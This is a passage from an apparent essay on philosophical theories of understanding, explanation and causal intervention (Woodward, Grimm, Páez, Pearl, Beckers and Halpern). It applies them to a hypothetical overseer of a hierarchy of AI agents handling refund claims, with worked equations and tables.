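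In the refund operation, an arrow from the rule to refusals similarly doesn't show whether a slightly stricter rule means 100 more refusals a day or 10,000, and the overseer needs to know roughly which. But the new measure is hard to apply to her because it requires an established scientific model, which a company that has just set up 1,111 agents is unlikely to have.

Their other addition, which is more useful for oversight, is that a scientist also understands the limits of her models. She can treat a basketball as a single point without spin to estimate the angle of a shot, but she knows not to use that model for advice about spin. If she estimates the fish in a lake from a net's catch, she knows that her figures can't include fish small enough to slip through the mesh. They say that a dependency model can't give anyone genuine scientific understanding where the scientific model it is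 based on doesn't apply, however well it does elsewhere.

An overseer's dashboard works like the net. If it counts only claims that reach a decision, it misses the customers who give up halfway, and a fall in refusals may mean only that the form has become harder to complete. Her four-variable model is also limited, because it comes from ordinary weeks. A product recall that doubled the number of claims might slow second review so much that it began to affect refusals. An overseer who gets all 12 pairs right but doesn't know that they hold only in ordinary weeks could be confidently wrong on the day of the recall.

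Linnemann and Michels have four factors where Dellsén had two, and they give conditions that a measure of understanding should meet but don't construct one. This makes it harder to compare Nadia with Omar. Whether awareness of limits is a separate factor is also debatable. Baumberger treats the ability to judge when a theory applies, which is much the same thing in practice, as part of grasping the theory well.

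### One kind of understanding or two?

So far, understanding a system has seemed different from understanding why something happened. Kvanvig thinks it is different. He imagines a physical system in which an electron is equally likely to go left or right, and it goes left. He argues that nothing explains why it went left rather than right, yet a physicist can understand the system. So understanding a system can't just mean having explanations.

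Khalifa has two objections. The first is that the physicist may understand the system by explaining other things about it, such as why it generally behaves as it does. She would then neither explain nor understand why the electron went left. The second is that chance events do have explanations. Physicists explain why a uranium-238 nucleus decayed by deriving the probability of decay from a theory and adding that the decay took place. If the nucleus had been americium-241, the probability would have been different. Khalifa thinks a similar explanation can be given even for why the electron went left rather than right.

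Dellsén finds this implausible. He says that to explain why the electron went left rather than right, we would seem to need something that made left more likely. If it had been a trillion times more likely to go right, citing that probability would make its going left more surprising. His argument is the stronger one here, but the point about explaining other things still stands. Case agents are similar, since language models usually choose their words partly at random. An overseer may be unable to explain why an agent refused one of two identical claims and accepted the other, but she can still explain why the operation refuses about 20% of claims, and that may be most of what she understands about the operation.

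Khalifa wants to reduce objectual understanding entirely to explanation. *Types of understanding* (Baumberger, 2011) summarises his proposal as the view that understanding a subject means understanding why some significant set of the facts about it hold. Baumberger objects that a person could have all those explanations separately and not see how they fit together. An overseer might learn from one log entry that the cost target caused the rise in refusals, and from another that it caused the rise in second review. If she never connects the two, she won't realise that restoring the old target would reverse both. Khalifa could treat the connection as one more thing to explain, namely why both figures rose in the same week. That reply seems fair, but the significant set would then have to include explanations of how the other facts are related, so a list of explained incidents wouldn't be enough.

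Baumberger also objects that some understanding involves no explanation. Eighteenth-century biologists classified animals by their anatomy and could predict whether a newly discovered species would be warm- or cold-blooded, but they couldn't explain why. Khalifa has argued elsewhere that in every such case a correct explanation would give greater understanding. That may well be true, but the biologists could still have had some understanding without one.

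Grimm also thinks there is only one kind of understanding, but he would start with dependence instead of explanation. His map of the spilled coffee has five variables: the knee, the time of day, the music, the colour of the cup and the spill. A single arrow runs from the knee to the spill. A map of the US House of Representatives would need many more arrows to show how members propose bills, form committees and choose leaders, and the person using it is interested in the whole instead of one event. Grimm considers these to be differences of degree. In both cases, people understand by accurately representing what depends on what.

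Grimm's view fits the refund operation well. The overseer who can explain only last week's rise has a small part of the map, while her colleague who knows the operation but missed the change in the cost target has the full map and lacks only the target's new value. Neither needs a different kind of understanding. Grimm's coffee map already shows that the music made no difference, so his view can also accommodate Galileo's argument.

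Páez (2019), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, applies Grimm's view to machine learning. Researchers in explainable AI have tried to make both single decisions and whole systems understandable. Páez argues that understanding a single decision requires some understanding of the system that made it. He gives the example of someone who knows only that greenhouse gases are warming the Earth. That person can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption the size of Krakatoa's, because the answers depend on how the atmosphere works. For Páez, understanding why something happened means understanding the relevant part of a system.

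He recommends helping people with simpler stand-in models, such as a decision tree that approximates a neural network. A stand-in should be as faithful to the original as possible, and its makers should be completely open about where it fails, which is close to what Linnemann and Michels later required of scientists. He is more sceptical of tools that let people change a system's inputs and watch its outputs. He thinks people who use them generalise from thin evidence and aren't genuinely reasoning about what would happen if things were different. That seems too harsh, and it fits poorly with his own remark that we can begin to understand a machine by adjusting a lever and watching the effects. A person who changes one input at a time does learn what the output depends on, though this tells her less about cases that differ from everything she has tried.

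Páez wrote about single machine learning models, but his argument also applies to agent hierarchies. Suppose a customer complains about one refused claim. The case agent's record may show only that the claim failed the refund rule. To understand why it failed this week, when it would have passed last month, the overseer has to know that the cost target affects the rule, but she doesn't need to know what the other 999 case agents did.

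If Grimm and Páez are right, a company can use incidents to teach an overseer how the whole operation works, because each incident she properly understands teaches her how part of it works. Baumberger's point about separate explanations suggests that the training should also include asking her, after she has explained the rise in refusals, what else the higher cost target changed.

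## Understanding as the ability to say what would change

An overseer who can say what else the higher cost target changed knows something about what depends on what. But second review also changed in the week refusals jumped, so she still needs a way to tell whether one thing depends on another or they only changed at the same time. The philosopher of science James Woodward (1997) proposes a test in *Explanation, Invariance, and Intervention*. Roughly, refusals depend causally on the refund rule if someone could change refusals by changing the rule. The main difficulty is saying which ways of changing the rule count.

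### What-if questions

Woodward's theory rivals Hempel's, which says that people explain an event by deriving it from a law and the conditions at the time. Woodward's handbook chapter *Explanation* describes two derivations that explain nothing. In the first, all men who regularly take birth control pills fail to get pregnant, and John Jones is a man who regularly takes them, so he fails to get pregnant. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills have nothing to do with it. In the second, someone who knows the angle of the sun calculates a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, as easily as she could calculate the shadow's length from the height. Yet the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is that tall.

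A physicist's explanation of the electric field around a long, charged wire is much better. She treats the wire as a row of tiny charges and adds up what each contributes. She finds that the field is proportional to the charge per metre and inversely proportional to the distance from the wire. She can say that doubling the charge would double the field, and that standing twice as far away would halve it. The same method gives the field if someone winds the wire into a coil. She also knows that it doesn't matter whether the wire is copper or iron.

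Woodward thinks the physicist's account is an explanation because it answers what-if questions, which ask how an outcome would differ if something else were different. The pills don't explain why Jones isn't pregnant, since Jones wouldn't have got pregnant without them either. For Woodward, an explanation only has to answer a range of such questions, so it doesn't need a law of nature. That helps someone overseeing agents that process refunds, since no known law of nature describes how they do it.

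Woodward counts only the what-if questions in which an intervention makes the change, because some others are misleading. For example, a fall in air pressure lowers the reading on a barometer and also brings on a storm. In one sense, there would have been no storm if the reading hadn't dropped, because the reading would have stayed up only if the pressure had. But nobody can prevent a storm by holding the barometer's needle still.

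### Four conditions on an intervention

An intervention is a change to one variable that affects an outcome, if at all, only through that variable. Gijsbers (2011), in *Explanation and determination*, quotes the four conditions that Woodward later gave in his book *Making Things Happen*. Suppose an engineer sets the rate of second review by hand to find out whether it affects refusals. Her action counts as an intervention if it meets these conditions:

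1. It changes the rate of second review. An instruction that the agents ignore tests nothing.
2. It overrides everything else that normally sets the rate. While she holds it at 40 claims per thousand, it stays there whatever the company does to the cost target.
3. It can reach refusals only through second review. If her message also tells the case agents to go easy on customers, refusals may fall for that reason.
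4. It is independent of anything else that affects refusals by another route. If she raises second review only in weeks when the company has lowered the cost target, refusals will fall in those weeks anyway.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives examples of how experimenters can violate the last two conditions. A useless drug may seem to work because patients feel better after taking any pill, which violates the third condition. An experimenter who looks up the air pressure and then sets the barometer's dial to match it violates the fourth. The dial reading will still correlate with the weather, even though he set it freely and by hand.

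None of the four conditions requires a person to make the change. A software fault could meet them all if it doubled second review for a day under a few team leads and did nothing else. Scientists call such events natural experiments.

Critics object that the definition is circular, since it uses causal words such as "changes" and "affects" to say what a cause is. Woodward accepts that he hasn't reduced causation to anything else. But he says the engineer can find out whether second review affects refusals without already knowing the answer, though she does need to know other causal facts, such as what else her message does. De Regt, whom Gijsbers quotes, thinks this defends a theory of how to test causal claims but not a theory of what they mean. Gijsbers replies that people get their first idea of a cause from their own experience of acting, and that Woodward's conditions extend that idea.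 The overseer doesn't need to settle this dispute, because she only wants a way to test causal claims.

Woodward also uses interventions to define direct causation. The cost target is a direct cause of refusals, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on the target would change refusals while all the other variables stay fixed. When the engineer holds the refund rule and second review fixed and lowers the target, refusals don't change, so the target isn't a direct cause. It is an indirect cause, because refusals do change once she lets the rule vary.

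She may need to hold some variables fixed because one variable can affect another by two routes that cancel out. In one of Gijsbers's examples, money sent to a poor country promotes development but also increases corruption, which holds development back. If the two effects balance exactly, sending more money makes no overall difference to development. Only someone who held corruption fixed would find out that the money otherwise promotes development.

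The same technique works for back-up causes, such as a fraud department that was about to order the stricter rule anyway. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a geneticist who suspects that one set of genes, G2, takes over whenever another, G1, stops working. She keeps G2 inactive, then varies G1 and watches for a change in the organism. The overseer could ask the fraud department to hold back its order, then restore the old cost target and see whether refusals fall.

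### Why a perfect fit fails once someone acts

Suppose three equations connect the cost target (C), the refund rule (T), second review (E) and refusals (R):

T = 1 + 2C

R = 5 + 3T

E = 40 − 10C

Each step up in the cost target makes the rule two points stricter, and each point of strictness adds three percentage points to refusals. Each step also takes ten claims per thousand away from second review, because second reviews cost money. (If the company checked more claims when money was tight, E would rise with C, and the argument would be the same with the sign reversed.) The target has stood at 0, 1 and 2 in different weeks:

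| Cost target (C) | Refund rule (T) | Second review (E) | Refusals (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 30 | 14 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 20 |

The overseer doesn't know the equations and has only the logs of E and R. She finds that R = 32 − 0.6E fits every week perfectly. The formula is also plausible, since second reviewers could be catching wrongful refusals, and fewer reviews would then let more of them through. With C at 2 and refusals at 20%, she decides to return second review to 40. By her formula, refusals should fall to 8%.

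The computer scientist Judea Pearl works out what will happen when somebody sets a variable by replacing that variable's equation and leaving the others alone. Here, E = 40 replaces E = 40 − 10C. The target is still 2, so T is still 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and R is still 5 + 3 × 5 = 20. The company now pays for 2,000 more second reviews a day, but refusals haven't changed.

If she sets T to 1 instead, she replaces T = 1 + 2C with T = 1, and R becomes 5 + 3 × 1 = 8. The cost target stays at 2 and second review stays at 20, so her line still predicts refusals of 20%.

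| Action when C = 2 | Second review (E) | Refusals predicted by the line | Actual refusals (R) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Lower C to 0 | 40 | 8 | 8 |
| Set E to 40 | 40 | 8 | 20 |
| Set T to 1 | 20 | 20 | 8 |

The line works when nobody interferes and when somebody changes the cost target, because in both cases the target still moves both figures. In the logs, a second review rate of 40 is a reliable sign that the target is 0 and the rule is lax. When the overseer sets the rate herself, it no longer depends on the target, so she can't infer the target or the rule from it. Pearl writes do(E = 40) to mean that somebody sets the rate to 40. If the overseer only observes E = 40, she should expect refusals of 8%, but after do(E = 40) with the target at 2, she should expect 20%.

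More logs of the same kind wouldn't help, because as long as only the cost target varies, the line will fit a thousand weeks as well as it fits three. The equations E = 40 − 10C and R = 32 − 0.6E describe a different operation, in which the target cuts second review and the cut raises refusals, but they give the same figures for both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such systems of equations "observationally equivalent", and on Woodward's approach the correct system is the one that correctly predicts what interventions would do.

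Real logs are less tidy, which can help the overseer. If the reviewing agents went offline one day and the number of refusals didn't change, she would have good evidence against her line. But noisy data don't always show what causes what. Woodward points out that a drop in air pressure could both lower the barometer reading and cause the storm, or the barometer could affect the pressure, which then causes the storm. In both cases, a forecaster who already knows the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the reading, so this statistical pattern can't show which arrangement is real.

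She can't use the line to decide what to do about refusals, but it will forecast next week's refusals correctly if the company carries on as before. She can also use it to detect other changes. A week that falls off the line, with second review at 20 and refusals at 8%, shows that something other than the cost target has changed.

Woodward's definition of explanation, which Gijsbers also quotes, separates the two equations for the same reason. To explain why refusals are at 20%, one needs a generalisation and the present value of the explaining variable, both at least roughly true. The generalisation must also correctly predict a different refusal rate for at least one intervention on that variable. R = 5 + 3T meets this condition because setting T to 1 does bring refusals to 8%, but R = 32 − 0.6E does not, since no intervention on second review changes refusals.

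### Invariance and depth

A relationship is invariant if it continues to hold when someone intervenes to change its variables. "All the coins in my pocket are dimes" may stay true through any change in the weather, but Woodward notes that it would be invariant only if putting another coin into the pocket turned that coin into a dime.

Invariance has limits and comes in degrees. A plant may grow by a fixed amount for each extra unit of water and fertiliser, as long as the changes are modest, but this relationship breaks down if someone heats the plant to 1,000°C. Woodward thinks a gardener can still use it to explain the plant's height within the range where it holds, even if she can't say exactly where that range ends. The laws of classical electromagnetism also have limits, and so does R = 5 + 3T, which gives an impossible refusal rate of 101% at T = 32.

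Hitchcock and Woodward (2003), in *Explanatory Generalizations, Part II*, use invariance to measure how deep an explanation is. A generalisation that holds under more changes supports deeper explanations. It can be more accurate than another generalisation over the same range of changes, or hold over a wider range. However, the range must not have many gaps. They imagine a law of falling bodies altered so that it is right for a few chosen heights and wrong for those in between, and they deny that it explains anything.

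Hitchcock and Woodward think the most fundamental way to improve an explanation is to turn a background condition into a variable. By Galileo's law, an object falls 4.9 metres in the first second, but this is true only near the surface of the Earth. On Mars the same fall takes about 1.6 seconds. Newton's laws give both results because they include the planet's mass and radius, so a physicist can use them to work out what would happen if those were different.

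The refund equations differ in depth too. Substituting the first into the second gives R = 8 + 6C. This equation is true and passes Woodward's test for an explanation, since lowering the target lowers refusals by the amount it gives. But an overseer who knows only this equation can't say what would happen if the company froze the rule.

She would also have more to relearn after a change. Suppose an engineer retrains the case agents so that each point of strictness adds two percentage points to refusals instead of three. One number changes in the first equation, from R = 5 + 3T to R = 5 + 2T, but both change in the second, from R = 8 + 6C to R = 7 + 4C, though the engineer altered only one thing. Woodward, drawing on the econometrician Trygve Haavelmo, prefers equations whose numbers can change one at a time, because they represent a system as a machine with separately adjustable parts.

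Depth, for Hitchcock and Woodward, concerns how the same system would behave in other conditions, rather than how many other systems fit the same description. A rule of thumb that held for every retailer's refund desk would be broad but might be shallow. This notion of depth suits an overseer, who is responsible for one operation and has to know how it would behave if somebody changed it.

These ways of being deeper can conflict, as Dellsén's measures of a dependency model can. A formula fitted to one plot of plants may predict their height better than a deeper theory of plant growth does. Hitchcock and Woodward accept this and don't offer a single score for depth.

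### From explaining to understanding

An explanation in a manual that nobody has opened gives nobody any understanding, so understanding requires more than the existence of an explanation. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, claims that a person understands something by being able to answer what-if questions about it. He treats understanding as an ability that consists of knowledge about what depends on what, rather than as a feeling or a flash of insight.

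According to Ylikoski, people can show that they understand something by controlling, predicting or explaining it. Someone who understands a machine better can repair more of its failures, predict its behaviour more precisely and in more conditions, and answer more varied questions about it. None of these abilities is the final test of understanding. A historian can't control the past. A skilled operator may run a machine well without being able to state the principles behind it, but in science that is not enough.

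The overseer with the fitted line can predict refusals in ordinary weeks as accurately as anyone, but she can't control or explain them, and she is wrong about what would happen if she changed second review. A company that judged her by her forecasts alone would rate her as highly as a colleague who knows all three equations.

Siegel, in *Scientific Understanding as Narrative Intelligibility*, accepts Woodward's theory of explanation but rejects the further claim about understanding. He uses an example from the philosopher David Lewis, in which Lewis writes a reference that gets someone a job. That person meets a partner there and has children and, later, grandchildren. "Lewis's letter caused the grandchildren to exist" is true, and it answers a what-if question, since without the letter they wouldn't exist. But a listener who hears only that sentence is likely to be puzzled.

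Mentioning the job, the partner and the children helps us understand, but adding that Lewis admired the person's dissertation, that the letter went by post, and that someone on the hiring committee thought highly of Lewis does not. Siegel says that both longer versions answer the same number of what-if questions, so that number can't explain why only one of them helps. He thinks a person understands when she sees how each event bears on the outcome, as she would in a story.

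This is a good objection to counting what-if questions, and Ylikoski has written elsewhere, with Jaakko Kuorikoski, that their number and precision determine how much someone understands. But the two versions answer different questions, since only the helpful one lets the listener say what would have happened if the couple had never met. Similarly, an overseer gains a lot from learning that the higher cost target works through the refund rule, but little from learning that the finance director set it on a Monday and announced it by email. Ylikoski can keep his view that understanding is an ability if he also says which questions matter. For a puzzling event, those would include questions about the steps between cause and effect.

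### Someone could memorise the answers

Someone could memorize the answer to every what-if question an examiner is likely to ask about the refund operation. By Ylikoski's criterion she seems to understand the operation, though she may only be reciting.

In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues raise the same problem about computers. They imagine two programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP finds the answer in a table of past observations and scores 83% on a test. EQUATION calculates it from Newton's laws and scores 76%, because its formula ignores air resistance. Anyone who equates understanding with test results must say that LOOK-UP understands falling better. Others will prefer EQUATION because it represents how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues aim only to clarify the disagreement, without taking sides.

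One reply is that a memorised table covers only the cases it lists. Suppose the overseer's table has entries for three values of the cost target, five settings of the refund rule and three of second review, plus the option of leaving the rule or second review alone. That makes 3 × 6 × 4 = 72 answers about refusals. If someone asks about a rule set at 2.5, she has no entry, while a colleague who knows that R = 5 + 3T can work out 12.5%. If the engineer retrains the case agents as before, all 72 answers become wrong, while the colleague has to correct only one number.

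Wilkenfeld bases a theory of understanding on this difference in *Understanding as Compression*. A fellow student memorised a long logic proof so that he could write it out quickly in an exam. He would have been lost if he had forgotten one step, whereas an experienced logician can rebuild the proof from a few basic facts and methods. For Wilkenfeld, understanding something means having a small, accurate core of information and being able to generate the rest from it.

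A small core isn't enough for understanding. The equation R = 32 − 0.6E compresses the overseer's logs about as far as possible and still misleads her. Wilkenfeld also asks for information useful in the context, which for a person who has to act should include the effects of her actions.

The harder version of the objection supposes that the table is complete. Ylikoski says that people judge whether someone understands by their performance, and that it doesn't matter what in the person's head produces it. So he would have to say that someone with a complete table understands. That is hard to accept, but nobody could learn such a table for a system of any real size. If each of ten variables can be left alone or set to one of five values, there are 6¹⁰ combinations, or more than 60 million. A person who can answer questions she couldn't prepare for has very likely grasped something general.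 The objection is more serious for a short exam with predictable questions, which a person could pass from memory.

### Some dependences are not causal

Larger animals use more energy, but not in proportion to their weight. By Kleiber's law, the energy an animal uses at rest is proportional to its mass to the power of 3/4. An animal 10,000 times as heavy as another therefore uses about 1,000 times as much energy. Simple geometry, based on the ratio of surface to volume, suggests a power of 2/3, and the heavier animal would then use about 460 times as much.

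Saatsi and Pexton (2013), in *Reassessing Woodward's account of explanation*, discuss a well-known explanation of the 3/4, which they choose for its form and not because every biologist accepts it. It starts from the networks, such as blood vessels, that carry resources round a body. They must supply every part of it, their smallest branches are the same size in every animal, and they waste as little energy as possible. From these assumptions biologists derive a network that branches in the same pattern at every scale, and a general formula for the power:

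b = d / (d + 1)

Here d is the number of dimensions the organism has. For three dimensions the formula gives 3/4. If all organisms were effectively flat, like flatworms, it would give 2/3.

That answers a what-if question and seems to help explain the law. But it makes little sense to talk about intervening on the number of dimensions that living things have, and Saatsi and Pexton deny that the dimensions cause the 3/4 exponent. If they are right, people can answer what-if questions and explain something without identifying a cause.

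Saatsi and Pexton see a drawback in dropping interventions from the theory altogether, because interventions help separate explanations from other correct answers to what-if questions. The period of a pendulum, the time it takes to swing back and forth, is 2π√(l/g), where l is its length and g the strength of gravity. A pendulum one metre long has a period of about two seconds. If its period were four seconds, its length would have to be four metres. That correctly answers a what-if question, but the period doesn't explain the length. On Woodward's account, this is because changing the length is a way of changing the period, and not the other way round. Saatsi and Pexton therefore suggest keeping the causal requirement for particular facts, such as the length of one pendulum, and dropping it for general regularities such as Kleiber's law. Gijsbers instead extends the idea of an intervention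 to mathematics.

An overseer has to deal with non-causal dependence too. If the ten case agents under one team lead started refusing every claim while the others stayed at 8%, the overall rate would rise to 8.92%. Those agents' decisions are part of what the overall rate measures, so they don't cause it to rise in the way that a strict rule causes refusals. The overseer should be able to answer this kind of what-if question, so it is better to let understanding cover both causal and non-causal dependence.

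When she chooses a remedy, though, she needs to know what an intervention would do. From R = 5 + 3T she can infer that if refusals are at 8%, the rule must be at 1. But ordering the case agents to refuse no more than 8% of claims wouldn't relax the rule. It would still be at 5, and the agents would have to break it to obey her.

### Some interventions are impossible, or change the system

The Moon's gravity causes the tides, but nobody can change the Moon's gravity to check. There may be no physically possible way to do so that meets the third condition on an intervention, because anything massive enough to move the Moon would probably also pull on the oceans directly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Woodward's reply that the causal claim is still legitimate, because Newton's theory allows us to work out what would happen if the Moon's gravity alone were different. The intervention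 therefore has to make sense, but it doesn't have to be something anyone could carry out.

This is a good defence of the theory, but it helps an overseer less than it helps an astronomer. Suppose she wants to know what would happen if the refund rule went up to 9. By her equation, refusals would reach 32%, which means turning down another 12,000 customers a day. She can't reasonably do that just to test the prediction. She also has no theory of case agents comparable to Newton's, only an equation that has held for settings between 1 and 5, so she has fairly good reason to trust it at 4 and much less at 9.

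She can try smaller changes. The company might relax the rule for ten of the 100 team leads, chosen at random, or replay old claims through a copy of the agents. A small trial can still mislead her if the managers notice which teams have become lenient and send them the most doubtful claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about laboratory models of earthquakes, where a process that hardly matters in a small model may matter a great deal at full size.

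In other cases an intervention is possible but disturbs the relationship we want to study. Hitchcock and Woodward return to the plant, whose height depends on how much water it gets. If a gardener waters it with a high-pressure hose, she damages it. If she pours a whole season's water on it on the last day, it won't suddenly grow tall. Hitchcock and Woodward think it matters little whether we say that the hose isn't a proper intervention, since it affects the plant other than through the amount of water, or that the relationship isn't invariant under that kind of watering.

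Agents that read and interpret messages are especially prone to this problem. An engineer might lower T from 5 to 1 by editing the refund rule without announcing the change, and refusals would fall to 8%. Or the top agent might send a note down the hierarchy saying that the rule is now more generous. If some case agents took the note to mean that refunds no longer matter and approved nearly everything, refusals might fall to 3%. The overseer would then overestimate how much the rule itself affects refusals.

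In the plant example, Hitchcock and Woodward recommend replacing the total amount of water with the amount in each week, so that the explanation includes the timing. The overseer could likewise treat the wording of the rule and the message that announces it as separate variables, though she can't keep splitting variables indefinitely in an operation with 1,111 agents. When she records that lowering the rule cut refusals, she should at least also record how she lowered it.

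## How simple a model of a very large system can be

The refund operation has 1,111 agents, and each could affect any of the other 1,110. That makes 1,111 × 1,110 = 1,233,210 possible dependencies. An overseer who spent one second on each would need about 343 hours, or more than eight working weeks. If each case agent had ten more agents under it, there would be 123,443,210 possible dependencies, and she would need more than 16 years.

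One agent directly instructs the other in only 1,110 of the original pairs. But agents can affect each other in other ways, for example by filling a queue that they share, so she can't rule out the remaining pairs by looking at the organisation chart. Any model she can keep in her head has to leave out almost all of the pairs. Her four variables (the cost target, the refund rule, second review and refusals) don't distinguish one agent from another. Whether these variables are enough depends on what difference the missing detail makes.

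### Does more detail always explain more?

Woodward's theory, interventionism, seems to count against such a simple model, because under it a deeper explanation answers more what-if questions. Franklin-Hall (2014), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's 'Variables Problem'*, argues that the most detailed explanation should then be the best. A driver who knows that pressing the accelerator speeds up the car can say what would happen if she pressed harder. Someone who knows how every part of the engine works can also say what would happen if a part failed. By the same reasoning, a full account of all 1,111 agents would explain refusals better than four variables do.

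Woodward had hoped to avoid this result with the philosopher Stephen Yablo's idea of proportionality, that a cause should contain just enough detail to account for its effect. In Yablo's example, a pigeon trained to peck at anything red pecks at a scarlet target. "It pecked because the target was red" seems a better explanation than "it pecked because the target was scarlet", since the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red too.

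Franklin-Hall replies that this depends on the alternatives. If we compare only scarlet and cyan, the pigeon pecks at one and not the other, so the scarlet explanation meets Woodward's definition of proportionality just as well as the red one. If we required an explanation to cover every possible way of producing the effect, the best one would be that somebody showed the pigeon a red target, fed it, tickled its chin or electrically stimulated its brain. That gives very little idea of what actually happened. Franklin-Hall calls this problem with such high-level explanations "explanatory hypoxia".

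An overseer might read in an incident report that refusals rose because the company had raised the cost target, an engineer had mistyped the refund rule, or a software update had made the case agents stricter. The report could be true, but she wouldn't know which change to undo.

Franklin-Hall concludes that interventionists need some further limit on the variables an explanation may use. John Campbell suggests preferring variables that people can manipulate. Franklin-Hall worries that good explanations would then depend too much on the tools people happen to have. Her objection is fair in astrophysics, where people can manipulate almost nothing, but it matters much less to an overseer, who wants a model largely to decide how to use the controls she has.

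### Two defences of simpler explanations

In *Explanatory Abstraction and the Goldilocks Problem*, Blanchard (2020) explains why interventionists can prefer "red" both to "scarlet rather than cyan" and to the long list. "Red" includes all the useful information in "scarlet rather than cyan", and more. It also includes the information that changing the colour alone would have stopped the pecking. The list leaves this out, because it doesn't rule out that somebody was tickling the pigeon, in which case the pigeon would have pecked at a blue target too. Interventionists want an explanation to identify changes that would have altered the outcome, so they have no reason to think that a longer list is always better. The overseer likewise has reason to prefer "because the company raised the cost target" to a list of three possible causes.

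Explanations can be too vague, but Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory autonomy*, is more concerned with detail. He admits his earlier definition of proportionality was inadequate, and now prefers whichever explanation more fully shows what the outcome depends on. But he counts only explanations that somebody can produce. Fundamental physics may determine stock prices, but no one has used it to explain a stock market crash. Similarly, Richard Feynman said in the 1950s that he didn't understand superconductivity, though he had helped create the basic theory of how electrons behave.

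That argument is weaker for AI agents than for stock markets. A company can record everything its agents do and run a copy of them under a different refund rule to see what happens. So it might be able to produce very detailed answers, even if they were too long for any person to follow. Woodward accepts that someone can produce an explanation that people can't follow.

Woodward's other argument is more useful here. Sometimes details that would otherwise matter make no further difference once we know the values of a few coarse variables, quantities that summarise many parts of a system. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance. For example, the movements of a gas's molecules affect how it behaves, but if the temperature, pressure and volume stay the same, almost any rearrangement of the molecules leaves its large-scale behaviour unchanged. For questions about that behaviour, a model with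 a few variables is then no worse than one that includes every molecule. Woodward doesn't claim that the simpler model would be better if we could have both.

Whether details are irrelevant in this way depends on the system. The physicists Nigel Goldenfeld and Leo Kadanoff describe the alternative as "model chaos", in which an engineer would have to keep track of quarks to model a bulldozer. Engineers can in fact ignore the quarks, but a company can't assume that the details of 1,111 agents are just as irrelevant, so it has to check its coarse variables one by one.

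### When a coarse variable is ambiguous

*Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, by Spirtes and Scheines, uses a made-up medical case to show how combining variables with different effects can mislead. Researchers find that total cholesterol seems to cause heart disease, and recommend lowering it. But total cholesterol combines LDL, which causes heart disease, with HDL, which prevents it. Two people can both have a medium total, yet the one with high LDL and low HDL has an 80% risk of heart disease, while the one with low LDL and high HDL has a 10% risk.

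"Set total cholesterol to medium" is therefore an ambiguous manipulation, because people can carry it out in different ways with different results. In the imagined population, 32 people in 100 have a medium total with the dangerous mixture and 12 have it with the safe one, so about 61% of people with a medium total get heart disease. A drug that gave patients a medium total could leave them with a risk of either 10% or 80%. A randomised trial of one drug would produce a single figure, without showing that another drug might have had the opposite effect. Spirtes and Scheines think it is more honest to give the whole range, or to say that the effect is unknown.

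They then change the numbers so that a medium total always brings a 30% risk, whatever the mixture. This makes total cholesterol a good variable for predicting heart disease, but it is still ambiguous for a second disease that depends on HDL alone. So whether a coarse variable is good enough depends on the outcome being predicted.

The refund operation has a similar problem if its 100 team leads can each set their own strictness, s, and the dashboard shows only the average. Suppose the finance director asks what the refusal rate would be if average strictness were 3. Each team handles the same number of claims, and the answer depends on how a team's refusals vary with its strictness:

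| Settings of the 100 teams | Average strictness | Overall refusals if a team refuses 5 + 3s | Overall refusals if a team refuses 5 + s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 3 | 3 | 14% | 14% |
| Half at 2, half at 4 | 3 | 14% | 15% |
| Half at 1, half at 5 | 3 | 14% | 18% |

With the first formula, half the teams in the bottom row refuse 8% of claims and half refuse 20%, which averages to 14%. With the second, they refuse 6% and 30%, which averages to 18%. The difference is 4,000 refusals a day, and the overseer can't predict it from the average.

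She doesn't need all 100 settings to get the right answer, though. For the second formula,

overall refusals = 5 + (average strictness)² + variance

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. When half the teams are at 1 and half at 5, every team is 2 away from the mean of 3, so the variance is 4 and the total is 5 + 9 + 4 = 18. She can therefore calculate the total from two numbers, the mean and the variance, instead of 100. If she knows only that the mean is 3 and that every setting is between 1 and 5, she can still tell the finance director that refusals will be between 14% and 18%.

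Even the first formula works only if the teams handle equal shares of the work. If the lenient half handled three quarters of the claims, overall refusals would be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11%, but the average team would still be at 3. She could fix this by weighting each team by its number of claims. The weighted average would be 2, and 5 + 3 × 2 gives 11%.

### Checking a simple model against a detailed one

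Computer scientists have turned this kind of check into a general theory, called causal abstraction. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, warn against replacing several variables with their sum if the same sum can lead to different outcomes. They also describe a case in which averages are safe, where the effects add up and each part has the same total effect. The formula 5 + 3s passes the check when the teams have equal workloads, but 5 + s² fails because a team's effect isn't proportional to its strictness.

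Their general test compares two ways of reaching a prediction. Suppose an engineer puts half the teams at 1 and half at 5. She can work out what every team will do and then summarise the results. Or she can summarise the change first, as "average strictness is 3", and put that into the simple model. Leaving aside background conditions, which the full definition also has to match, the simple model passes if

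τ(M_L(i)) = M_H(ω(i))

for every allowed intervention i. M_L is the detailed model and M_H the simple one. The function τ summarises an outcome, and ω translates a detailed intervention into a simple one. With 5 + s², the left side is 18% and a simple model that assumes every team is at the average gives 14% on the right, so it fails.

Whether a simple model works depends on which interventions are allowed. In one of Beckers and Halpern's examples, a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements to influence 99 voters. The voters belong to three groups of 33, and people in the same group respond to the advertisements in the same way. A model can replace the 99 votes with three group totals, as long as the campaign only chooses advertisements. If somebody made the third voter vote yes, it wouldn't be clear what to change in the simple model.

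An overseer's model can have the same limitation. If the company always gives every team the same strictness, average strictness predicts refusals correctly even with 5 + s², because the variance is always zero. The model would pass every test the company ran, then fail as soon as team leads chose their own settings. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) notes that a test is weaker when it allows few interventions, and describes a simple model that passes an early version of the test although one of the causal links is missing. Beckers and Halpern tightened the definition partly because the early version let engineers choose too freely how to translate interventions.

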